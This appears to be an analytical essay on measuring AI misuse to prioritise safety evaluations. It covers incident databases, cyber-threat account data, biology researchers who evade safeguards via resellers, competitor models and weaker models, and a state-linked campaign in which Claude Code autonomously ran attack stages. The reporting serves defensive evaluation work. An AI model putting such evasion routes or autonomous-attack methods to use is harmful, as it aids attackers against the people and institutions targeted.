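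Analysts can rarely check a record based on news reports against what actually happened. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because the state requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025.

The correlation between the two records' monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Allowing for news reports to arrive two months late raised it only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

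Abraham and colleagues then used each record to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

*κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062*

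A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. Over the next six months, the average level of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, though not statistically significantly, because journalists were writing more about self-driving cars. An evaluator who relied on the news record would have seen no sign that Cruise had stopped operating.

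The comparison is slightly unfair to the database, which includes near misses, software faults and incidents outside California, while the state counts only collisions. The database also had no more than four self-driving incidents in any month, too few for a reliable monthly pattern. Still, self-driving cars should be easy for a news-based record to cover, because they crash in public and interest journalists. Fraud committed at home with a chatbot attracts much less attention, so news-based records of misuse are unlikely to do better.

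Neither record of incidents can show the crash rate without mileage. Mengesha and colleagues looked at national figures, which include 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. An evaluator who saw only the crash counts would have thought the cars were becoming more dangerous.

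Abraham and colleagues conclude that a formula applied to news reports is inadequate, but that experts who know the industry could still judge what phase a harm is in by reading the reports. As an example, they identify Waymo's arrival and Cruise's arrival and departure from the incident reports. Their conclusion is plausible, but they didn't test it on a panel that hadn't seen the official figures, and all three events were already well known.

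### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

Statements about how fast AI misuse is growing are in demand. According to Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database published a blog post in 2026 calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

Abraham and colleagues tried to measure how deepfake risk changed, using 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw counts stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and then surged. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that people give to software projects, for eight deepfake tools as a proxy for exposure, and gave older stars less weight. They also adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake". After these adjustments, they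 found a lasting shift to higher risk in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure to misuse, because they count students who star a tool and never open it but miss criminals who make hundreds of fake videos with a commercial app. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of the whole period, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the danger had eased or the number of stars had just grown faster than the danger.

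The date of the break also depends on the settings, and others move it to September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. The months after March 2022 count as "endemic and unmitigated" in a scheme with three phases but as "endemic and mitigated" in the one with six, which could lead a government to opposite conclusions about whether its policies were working. The raw counts alone were enough to show that deepfake incidents clearly reached a higher level at some point in those years.

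### Knowing when to give no answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that makes it harder to claim more than the data support. An analyst first writes a precise monitoring question, which serves as the case definition. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

If exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling, it is "mitigating". If exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per unit is rising and "receding" when it isn't.

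Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers of evidence:

1. The analyst reads the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The analyst gives the result the same level of confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. The analyst also draws no conclusion when the data cannot show whether harm or exposure is growing faster.

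The main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. The AI Incident Database has few matching entries, so Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all US chatbot users and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's tests of its own models suggested that about 60% of the answers were unsatisfactory until July 2025, about 20% over the next two months and about 8% after that.

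By this estimate, harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while exposure tripled. The share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the problem as "mitigating". They gave this label a probability of only 59%, with a 32% chance that the trend was too uncertain to classify.

The result depends heavily on one company's account of its own products. The estimate for 2024 is more than a million times the number of harmful conversations in the matching database entries. That gap suggests that most misuse goes unrecorded, but no multiplier of that size could be trusted for anything else. The provider's own usage statistics made the estimate possible, and outsiders seldom get such data.

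For misuse, the method usually produces no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. Verizon's annual survey of breaches recorded 117 at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next, while its total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed data. Failed attacks were largely missing from the figures, probably because firms deal with them internally, so Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate exposure and abstained. They also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes, although complaints about investment fraud in general had risen by half.

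They explain that their method assumes risk builds up through recorded use, whereas attackers "declare nothing". Evaluators still have to decide what to test next month when a kind of misuse is left unclassified, but the label can affect their decision. An evaluator who sees a low count beside the word "unclassifiable" has less excuse to cut the tests for that kind of misuse.

### When the people counted are hiding

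Concealment distorts estimates based on victims' reports the least, because people who have lost money can describe what happened in a survey even if the police never identify the thief. Researchers could therefore estimate how many frauds occur for each one recorded, and update that ratio over time. They could perhaps do the same for ransomware and faked sexual images. Shame will keep some victims quiet, and many won't know whether the criminal used AI, but researchers could still learn roughly how far the record is off for these harms, which reactive prioritization requires.

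Comparisons of detected misuse over time can mislead if the share of misuse that providers detect changes. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a constant bias cancels out. If a provider detects 10% of misuse in both years, a doubling in detected cases means a doubling in real ones. But abusers change their behaviour when providers ban them, so the share detected may not stay constant. If it falls from 40% to 20% because abusers have learned to disguise their requests, real cases can double without any change in the number detected.

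Providers can count their own conversations, so they have a good measure of general use. Dividing detected misuse by that total corrects for growth in the service, but it does not show how many people attempted misuse or what share of misuse was detected. Capture-recapture, which estimates a hidden total from the overlap between separate samples, is weaker still, because someone who hides well from one investigator will probably hide well from others.

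Another approach is to study a small group thoroughly and apply the result to everyone. *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers* did this early in the 2009 flu pandemic with travellers returning from Mexico, whom health services in their home countries watched closely. It estimated at least 113,000 to 375,000 cases among Mexican residents in April alone, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times the number confirmed. An AI provider could similarly have investigators read a random sample of the conversations that its classifiers did not flag, if it could do so without invading users' privacy.

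Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations could work well for measuring common misuse but would be nearly useless for rare misuse. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 involved fraud, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten examples, enough for a rough estimate. Suppose, however, that investigators found nobody in the sample planning a biological attack. By the same rule as for years without an incident, the 95% upper bound would be 3 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations, as many as 30,000 could still involve such planning. To lower that bound to ten conversations, the investigators would have to read roughly 30 million without finding a case.

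Investigators would also have to recognise misuse when they read it. An investigator who found one of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutrally worded prompts in a random sample would probably have passed it as ordinary work.

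## Whether the misuse that is seen resembles the misuse that matters most

An evaluator could correct for every missing case and still choose the wrong tests, because the most common misuse may do far less harm than a rare kind. Careful abusers are also harder to catch than careless ones, so the people a provider bans may differ from the people most able to cause a disaster.

### Common techniques and dangerous ones

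In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the techniques to ATT&CK, the catalogue that Lukošiūtė and Swanda used for their prompts. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could do. Risk analysts more often multiply such factors, but then a single zero makes the whole score zero. Someone who had built working malware but not yet used it could therefore score zero. Adding the factors still gives such people a positive score, though the total measures how worrying an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

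| What people used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a breached network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The 54 accounts in the last row had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. No other technique was as strong a sign of a high-risk user. Several other techniques that attackers use once inside a network, such as stealing stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the riskiest users as among users overall. Targeted phishing was about equally common among the riskiest and the least risky users.

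An evaluator who ranked techniques by frequency would have tested whether models can write and disguise malware, and might never have tested whether they can move through a network. The malware tests would be worth running, but nearly every attacker uses malware, so these tests would miss what distinguishes the dangerous attackers. An evaluator who starts from a threat model can identify the neglected skill directly, as in Gekker and colleagues' example of software developers who attack their own employer.

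Weighting each technique by its risk score would not have changed the order. If the 560 malware accounts had an average score, their scores would total about 26,000, while the scores of the 54 accounts linked to movement inside a network total about 3,000. Such movement would rank above malware only if each of those 54 accounts did more than ten times as much harm as a typical malware account. That is possible, since one breach of a large company can expose millions of people, but the scores can't reflect a difference that large because the maximum, 100, is only about twice the average.

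### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the riskiest user was a suspected state-sponsored group that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic had made the group's espionage campaign public in November 2025. The group's risk score was 100, but it used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as the group, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The number also varied little with skill, from an average of about 16 among the least skilled users to about 20 among the most skilled.

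The group stood out for its use of automation. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary hacking tools and built software that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack. The agent ran the commands and decided what to do next, and people stepped in only at a few important points.

ATT&CK had no category for a model running a whole attack by itself. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, so the totals gave no sign that one was missing. Guru and colleagues noticed the gap from how the group had combined its techniques. An evaluator who ranked techniques by severity would have done better than one who ranked them by frequency, because they would have tested movement inside a network. But neither ranking would have led to a test of whether a model can run the whole attack.

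Automated attacks have since become common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says that the group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes similar intrusions using ready-made attack software. On 1 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to many incidents involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

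CISA adds that these tools change only the speed and scale at which attackers work, not their techniques. A count of techniques could therefore look much the same today as before the campaign.

Supporters of reactive prioritization can argue from this case that the most important development of the year was in a provider's records before it became widespread. Critics can answer that it was one account among hundreds, and that a count would have obscured it. Observed misuse seems to have been a good guide for people who studied the strangest cases closely, but a poor one for people who only counted cases.

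### How far to trust the study

Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. These accounts probably belonged to people who used Claude a lot. Someone who asked for one crucial piece of help and left would be less likely to appear.

Some techniques common in real attacks, such as tampering with a victim's cloud services, rarely appeared in the data. Attackers may not need AI for these techniques, they may use another company's model, or Anthropic may fail to detect this misuse. An evaluator would want to respond differently to each explanation, but the study provides no way to tell which is correct.

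Anthropic also designed the risk score. The score includes possible damage, and an attacker who is already inside a network can usually do more damage, so some of the gap between 56.4 and 46.8 may come from how the score is defined. Guru and colleagues checked one component of the score, users' technical skill, by removing it. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking as a whole barely changed.

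The study's trend is the hardest result to interpret. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In an invented example, 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk people misuse a model in each period:

| Period | Low-risk users caught | Higher-risk users caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
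|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 33% |
| Second six months | 200 (20%) | 250 (25%) | 56% |

The same rise appears even though the abusers have not changed. Guru and colleagues cite other evidence of a real shift, an 8.9% rise in account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a breached system) and an 8.6% fall in phishing. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small compared with the jump in the scores, and better detection could have affected them too.

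### Five biological cases

No comparable dataset exists for biological misuse. The closest is a set of five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. All five involved working scientists whose research on viruses or toxins could lead to medicines but could also help someone make a weapon. None of the scientists is known to have asked for a weapon.

Anthropic's earlier safeguards were mainly meant to stop amateurs from recreating known weapons, but these users were professionals, several of them on state-supported projects. They wanted help with grant applications, study design, data analysis and computer modelling. These cases revealed both a different actor and a different application from the ones evaluators feared, as Goldstein and Sastry had warned observed use might.

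The scientists also reached Claude through intermediaries, which made them hard to see. Anthropic does not offer its service in some countries, and resellers get around this by holding accounts elsewhere and passing on their customers' requests. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Another operator ran a platform for dozens of life scientists and sent their requests through a service that retains no data, so investigators had no stored record to read.

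Blocking did not always end the work. The platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. In another case, safeguards on stronger models blocked a researcher's work, so the researcher spent several weeks using Anthropic's weakest models, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that those models gave limited help, mostly with planning and clerical tasks. The safeguards therefore did some good by moving this work to weaker models, but they did not stop it.

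In three of the five cases, Anthropic's biological classifier let most or all of the work through. For the two toxin projects this was deliberate, because the classifier targets known weapons that could kill on a large scale, and a stricter one would block a lot of medical research. A record of only the classifier's alarms would have left these projects out.

Given these cases, evaluators could test whether a model speeds up experts over weeks of ordinary-looking work, as well as whether it answers an amateur's dangerous question. They could also test models in combination. A capability evaluation normally covers a single model, but a scientist can send most of a project to a strong model and the parts it refuses to a permissive one.

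### What the biological cases can support

Anthropic calls the cases evidence of serious dual-use research by state-linked groups that routinely get around its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It does not claim that the scientists meant harm. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, says it doesn't know whether one project was meant for weapons, though he finds such research at a military institute concerning.

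Malicious intent may be impossible to detect in conversations. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Scientists in a modern equivalent could use AI without revealing the programme's purpose, because they would not know it themselves. Anthropic also suggests that people who state a malicious aim tend to be unsophisticated. If so, a provider that looks for stated intent will mostly catch the least capable malicious users.

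The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips's news article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, nonetheless describes all 35 as potentially concerning.

Geography also affected which cases Anthropic found. All five involved people evading its regional restrictions, and its 30-day search covered only certain states' institutions. A scientist doing identical work in a permitted country would not break the regional rules or appear in that search. The cases therefore can't show that dangerous research is concentrated in the countries Anthropic excludes.

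Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions, their countries and the agents they worked on. It had good reasons, since the scientists may be innocent and the details could be dangerous, but readers have to take the company's word for the facts and for what they mean. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an anonymous social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements uncritically. One such complaint is weak evidence of wider doubt, though the point about verification is correct.

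Two former US officials read the report before publication and took it seriously. Andrew Weber, who was responsible for biological defence at the Pentagon, called the cases "chilling examples" of weapons developers using AI, according to Volz, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors are trying to use AI covertly to make pathogens. Their expertise gives their views some weight, but reviewing a report is different from examining the conversations behind it.

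*Review of the CB risk determination* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessments of its own models, calling it "highly concerning" that Anthropic did not ask third parties to verify its conclusions about chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1. A government agency or a vetted outside team could read the conversations from the five cases in confidence and publish only whether it agrees, which would answer most of the doubts without exposing anyone.

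Someone also has to decide which research is suspicious. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. These judgments affect what gets recorded as misuse, as well as the scientists themselves. Another company might flag ten of the same 35 research efforts, or none, and evaluators who followed its findings would run different tests.

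### People who leave no record

Provider telemetry does not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers. In the report, Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended his use of Claude for design work, but the finished system was unaffected because it runs on local models. A Chinese military researcher likewise used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only the part of the work done with Claude.

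Investigators sometimes find such users through their attacks. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. American providers' telemetry would not cover any of this, whether the hackers ran the models themselves or used DeepSeek's own service.

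The method works for cyberattacks because they leave traces on the victims' machines. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan a biological attack leaves no comparable traces until the attack. Zhang makes a related point about catalogues such as ATT&CK, which analysts build from behaviour they have already observed. Behaviour that nobody has observed has no entry, so an evaluator who works through the catalogue will not test for it.

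Services that retain no data leave a smaller gap, and providers are trying to close it. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Automated monitoring can catch the kinds of misuse its designers anticipated. But if a provider keeps no conversations, its investigators can't search past conversations for a kind of misuse they learn about later.

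Good safeguards can widen the gap between the misuse that is seen and the misuse that matters most, because they can drive people to models the provider can't monitor. Suppose 100 people a month ask a provider's model for help with something dangerous. The provider improves its safeguards, and 70 of them switch to a downloaded model. Recorded attempts fall by 70%, although just as many people are trying. An evaluator who relied on recorded attempts would cut the tests for this misuse, when it would make more sense to test the downloaded model.

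The evidence is mixed on whether the most dangerous people go unseen, even though they have the most reason to hide. The espionage group had state backing, yet it ran its campaign through a closed American model that the provider monitored. Members of a criminal collective in Anthropic's September report stole data on an enormous scale, and one of them carelessly exposed the address of his server. Capable attackers evidently accept some risk of detection to get a better model. They will do so only while the best closed models are clearly better than the downloadable ones, which are months behind.

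### How a search can confirm itself

Even within a provider's own records, the cases that investigators find depend on where they look. Suppose fraud and malware are equally common, and a team has 100 hours each quarter to search for them. Each hour spent searching for either one turns up one case. The team happens to begin with 60 hours on fraud and 40 on malware, so it finds 60 cases of fraud and 40 of malware, which seems to confirm the split. If the team then divides its time in proportion to its finds, it will keep the same split indefinitely and never learn that the two are equally common.

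Things get worse if the team moves ten hours each quarter towards whichever kind produced more cases.

| Quarter | Hours on fraud | Hours on malware | Fraud cases found | Malware cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

After a year, the record no longer contains any malware. An evaluator who saw only the last two columns would conclude that fraud was increasing and malware was disappearing.

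In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that something like this can happen when police use software to decide where to patrol. They modelled a single officer and two districts with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it to the urn and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. Each discovery in a district therefore makes future visits to it more likely.

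When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. That value depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws, not on the true crime rates.

When the rates differ even slightly, the officer ends up in one district all the time. If the urn holds *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> balls for the two districts, and a visit to each reveals a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub> or λ<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the next new ball belongs to district A is:

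*n<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)*

The crime rate enters this formula both directly, as λ, and through *n*, because a district with more crime has already collected more balls. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second district's share of visits approaches 100%, although that district has only about 52% of the crime.

A provider could drift in the same way. If malware were 10% more common than fraud, and a team began by spending equal time on each and then divided its time every quarter in proportion to the cases it had just found, the ratio of time spent on malware to time spent on fraud would grow by 10% every quarter. After six years, the team would be spending about ten times as long on malware as on fraud.

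Ensign and colleagues also simulated two real districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol there.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the police are, so they weaken the feedback loop without removing it. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the busier district would get about 60% of the patrols. The error is that small only if residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. For AI misuse, the equivalent reports are complaints from victims, which are very uneven. Fraud victims sometimes complain, but someone planning a biological attack has no victims yet. Outside reports might therefore keep fraud in the record but not the misuse that would be worst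 to miss.

### Signs of the loop in AI monitoring

Providers use what they have already found to decide what to search for next. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. This is sensible because those techniques mark the most dangerous users. But it means that movement inside networks, one of these techniques, will appear more often in next year's data even if attackers don't change their behavior.

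The loop can also affect capability evaluations. In 2026 Anthropic's investigators found people using Claude to develop software for missiles, drones and other conventional weapons, which its earlier threat reports had not covered. Anthropic says it launched classifiers for weapons development and that its Frontier Red Team built new evaluations of how well models can do such work. The evaluations seem worthwhile, since models were making steady progress on the simulated tasks, but they are also a clear example of reactive prioritization. Better classifiers will probably lead to more recorded cases, which could look like a reason for still more testing.

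The comparison with policing has limits. An officer can be in only one district at a time, but a provider can run many classifiers on every conversation, so searching for fraud does not prevent it from searching for malware. Skilled investigators and the specialists who build each classifier are scarcer, so the loop is likely to be strongest where a case takes a lot of human work to recognise, as the five biological cases did.

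### Correcting for where people looked

Survey statisticians have a standard remedy, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each case by the inverse of the chance of finding it. In the example, the team divides its 60 fraud cases by 0.6, the share of its time spent on fraud, and its 40 malware cases by 0.4. Both come to 100, so fraud and malware are equally common.

Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. If both districts have the same amount of crime, 90 discoveries in the first and 10 in the second are reduced to nine in each. In their simulations, this correction brought the patrols close to the right split. They correct only the discovered crimes, because reported crimes do not depend on where officers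 went. A provider would do better to weight its cases than to discard them, since each may contain details useful to an evaluator.

To apply either version, a provider has to record how much effort it spent looking for each kind of misuse, as well as what it found. Finding 40 cases in 40 hours of searching should lead to a very different conclusion than finding 40 in 4,000 hours. Publishing both figures would help outside evaluators too.

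Weighting becomes unreliable when a team spends little time looking for a kind of misuse. Suppose it spends 990 hours on one kind and 10 on another, and each turns up once every ten hours on average. The team should find about 99 cases of the first and one of the second, and both correctly scale up to 100 cases per 1,000 hours. But there is a 37% chance that the ten hours produce no cases, which would make the estimate zero, and two cases would make it 200. Weighting can't produce an estimate for a kind of misuse that the team spends no time on.

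The correction also assumes that an hour of searching is equally productive everywhere. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and they warn that their remedy may fail if this is wrong. This assumption is surely wrong for AI misuse, because an hour spent looking for crude scams will find more cases than an hour spent looking for well-disguised weapons research, even if both are equally common.

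### Searching at random

Another way to break the loop is to choose some searches at random. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who went to a random district each day would eventually learn the true rates, because earlier discoveries would not affect later visits. A provider could set aside part of its investigators' time and divide it among kinds of misuse at random, regardless of what the classifiers had flagged that quarter.

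A provider can study rare misuse better by sampling at random within a group where a threat model suggests the danger is greatest than by sampling from all conversations. Suppose 10 million people use a service, 2,000 of them do advanced work on dangerous pathogens, and 20 of those deserve an investigation. If investigators review 200 accounts drawn from the whole service, they will almost certainly find none of the 20. If they draw the 200 from the group of 2,000, they will find two on average. Since they reviewed a tenth of the group, finding two would give the correct estimate of 20, though there is about a one in eight chance that they find none.

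This combines the two approaches. The threat model determines which group to examine, so the search does not depend on past cases, and the random draw keeps investigators from returning to the sort of account they caught last time. The sample also shows how much harmless work the group does, which an evaluator needs to know before recommending a safeguard that would block it.

Anthropic's 30-day search had some of these advantages. It covered a defined set of institutions, so the company could report that most of the activity it found was ordinary science. A fuller version would cover similar laboratories in countries where Claude is available, plus a small sample of everyone else's activity in case the threat model was wrong about which group to watch. It would still miss people who use downloaded models. For them, evaluators have to rely on threat models, outside investigators and tests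 of the models themselves.

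## How well threat models have predicted misuse

When evaluators cannot observe misuse, they must rely on threat models, and the analysts who write these models make mistakes of their own. They often start from a famous scenario, such as a fake video that swings an election. They may imagine an adversary who thinks as they do, a bias that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. They also tend to leave out dull harms like invoice fraud. A team that reserves a third of its time for harms nobody has seen wastes that time if its threat models cover the wrong ones.

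Past forecasts give some idea of how often threat models predict misuse correctly, but the well-known ones can't give a success rate because people retell the embarrassing forecasts and forget those that came true. In 2018, for example, Miles Brundage and colleagues predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that attackers would use AI to automate laborious cyberattacks, as the espionage group did in 2025. The well-known forecasts are more useful for showing which part of a forecast was wrong, such as the actor, purpose or scale.

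### Encryption in the 1980s

According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. Those break-ins did not happen. The misuse came from criminals, who used encryption to hide evidence such as images of child abuse.

Goldstein and Sastry tell this story in two sentences and cite no source, but at least one senior official had voiced a similar fear. Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency, warned in 1979 that open discussion of cryptography could damage the government's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect its own.

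The analysts were right that encryption would matter, but wrong about who would misuse it and why. Their threat model would have led an evaluator to test whether the published code helped someone attack a government network. It would have been more useful to test whether the code helped someone encrypt a hard drive so that the police couldn't read it.

The comparison may be unfair to the analysts. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000, which may have kept some of it from hostile governments. Police also complain publicly about devices they can't search, while intelligence agencies seldom announce which foreign messages they can't read, so criminal use of encryption would look like the bigger problem even if foreign use were just as serious.

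### Propaganda and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, before elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum stressed the danger that AI would make both easier to produce.

Researchers later found few cases of AI-generated misinformation in the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 AI-generated fakes that went viral during the UK general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. It found no clear evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half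 of them. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

The forecasters seem to have been right that models could write convincing political text, as the experiment with letters to state legislators had already shown. But they seem to have been wrong about the bottleneck, because propagandists already had enough text and lacked people willing to read it.

This evidence is incomplete because counts of viral fakes leave out ordinary-looking comments that nobody recognised as machine-written, and because researchers find it hard to measure whether any propaganda changes votes. It is also hard to judge whether the forecast was right. The experts ranked a broad risk that included misinformation written by people, and they didn't say how many fakes they expected or how many voters would believe them.

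In 2019 the company Deeptrace looked for deepfake videos online and found that 96% of them were pornography made without the subject's consent. An evaluator who followed the debate about political deepfakes would have focused on a use that made up at most 4% of the videos.

### Opposite choices by two developers

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" for the other three. It later dropped persuasion from the framework.

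OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explained that the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In effect, OpenAI moved persuasion from anticipatory to reactive prioritization.

The change fits the criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Propaganda usually works slowly and meets opposition, so its harm is rarely immediate or impossible to remedy. There was also little sign in the 2024 elections of harm that people could not have done with older tools.

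Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, the framework's label for dangers that need more study before OpenAI tracks them. The complaint is fair, because weak evidence of harm is a reason to test less often, but without any research there may be no evidence at all.

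Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had much the same public evidence, but they were forecasting different threats. The fears about 2024 were mostly about fake articles, images and recordings, while Google's threat model is about a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of conversations in high-stakes situations.

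There is experimental evidence that language models can persuade people on political issues. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people to start the conversation.

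Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests that reaching an audience is still the hard part of an influence operation. Most of the content from the nine operations it describes attracted little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and hardly anyone responded. The operations backed by state media reached the most people. One supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast every day.

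The people behind the radio operation also used Claude to manage staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, scored articles by the station's staff, and recommended whom to dismiss. A threat model about persuasive writing would not have included any of these tasks. An evaluator who had read the case might test how well a model can run an organisation that spreads propaganda, which may matter more than how persuasively it writes.

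### Predicting pandemics from animal viruses

Virologists have had a similar argument about prediction. In 2018 the founders of the Global Virome Project proposed to catalogue most of the unknown viruses in mammals and birds. They estimated that there were about 1.67 million, of which 631,000 to 827,000 might be able to infect people. Finding around 70% of them would take ten years and cost $1.2 billion.

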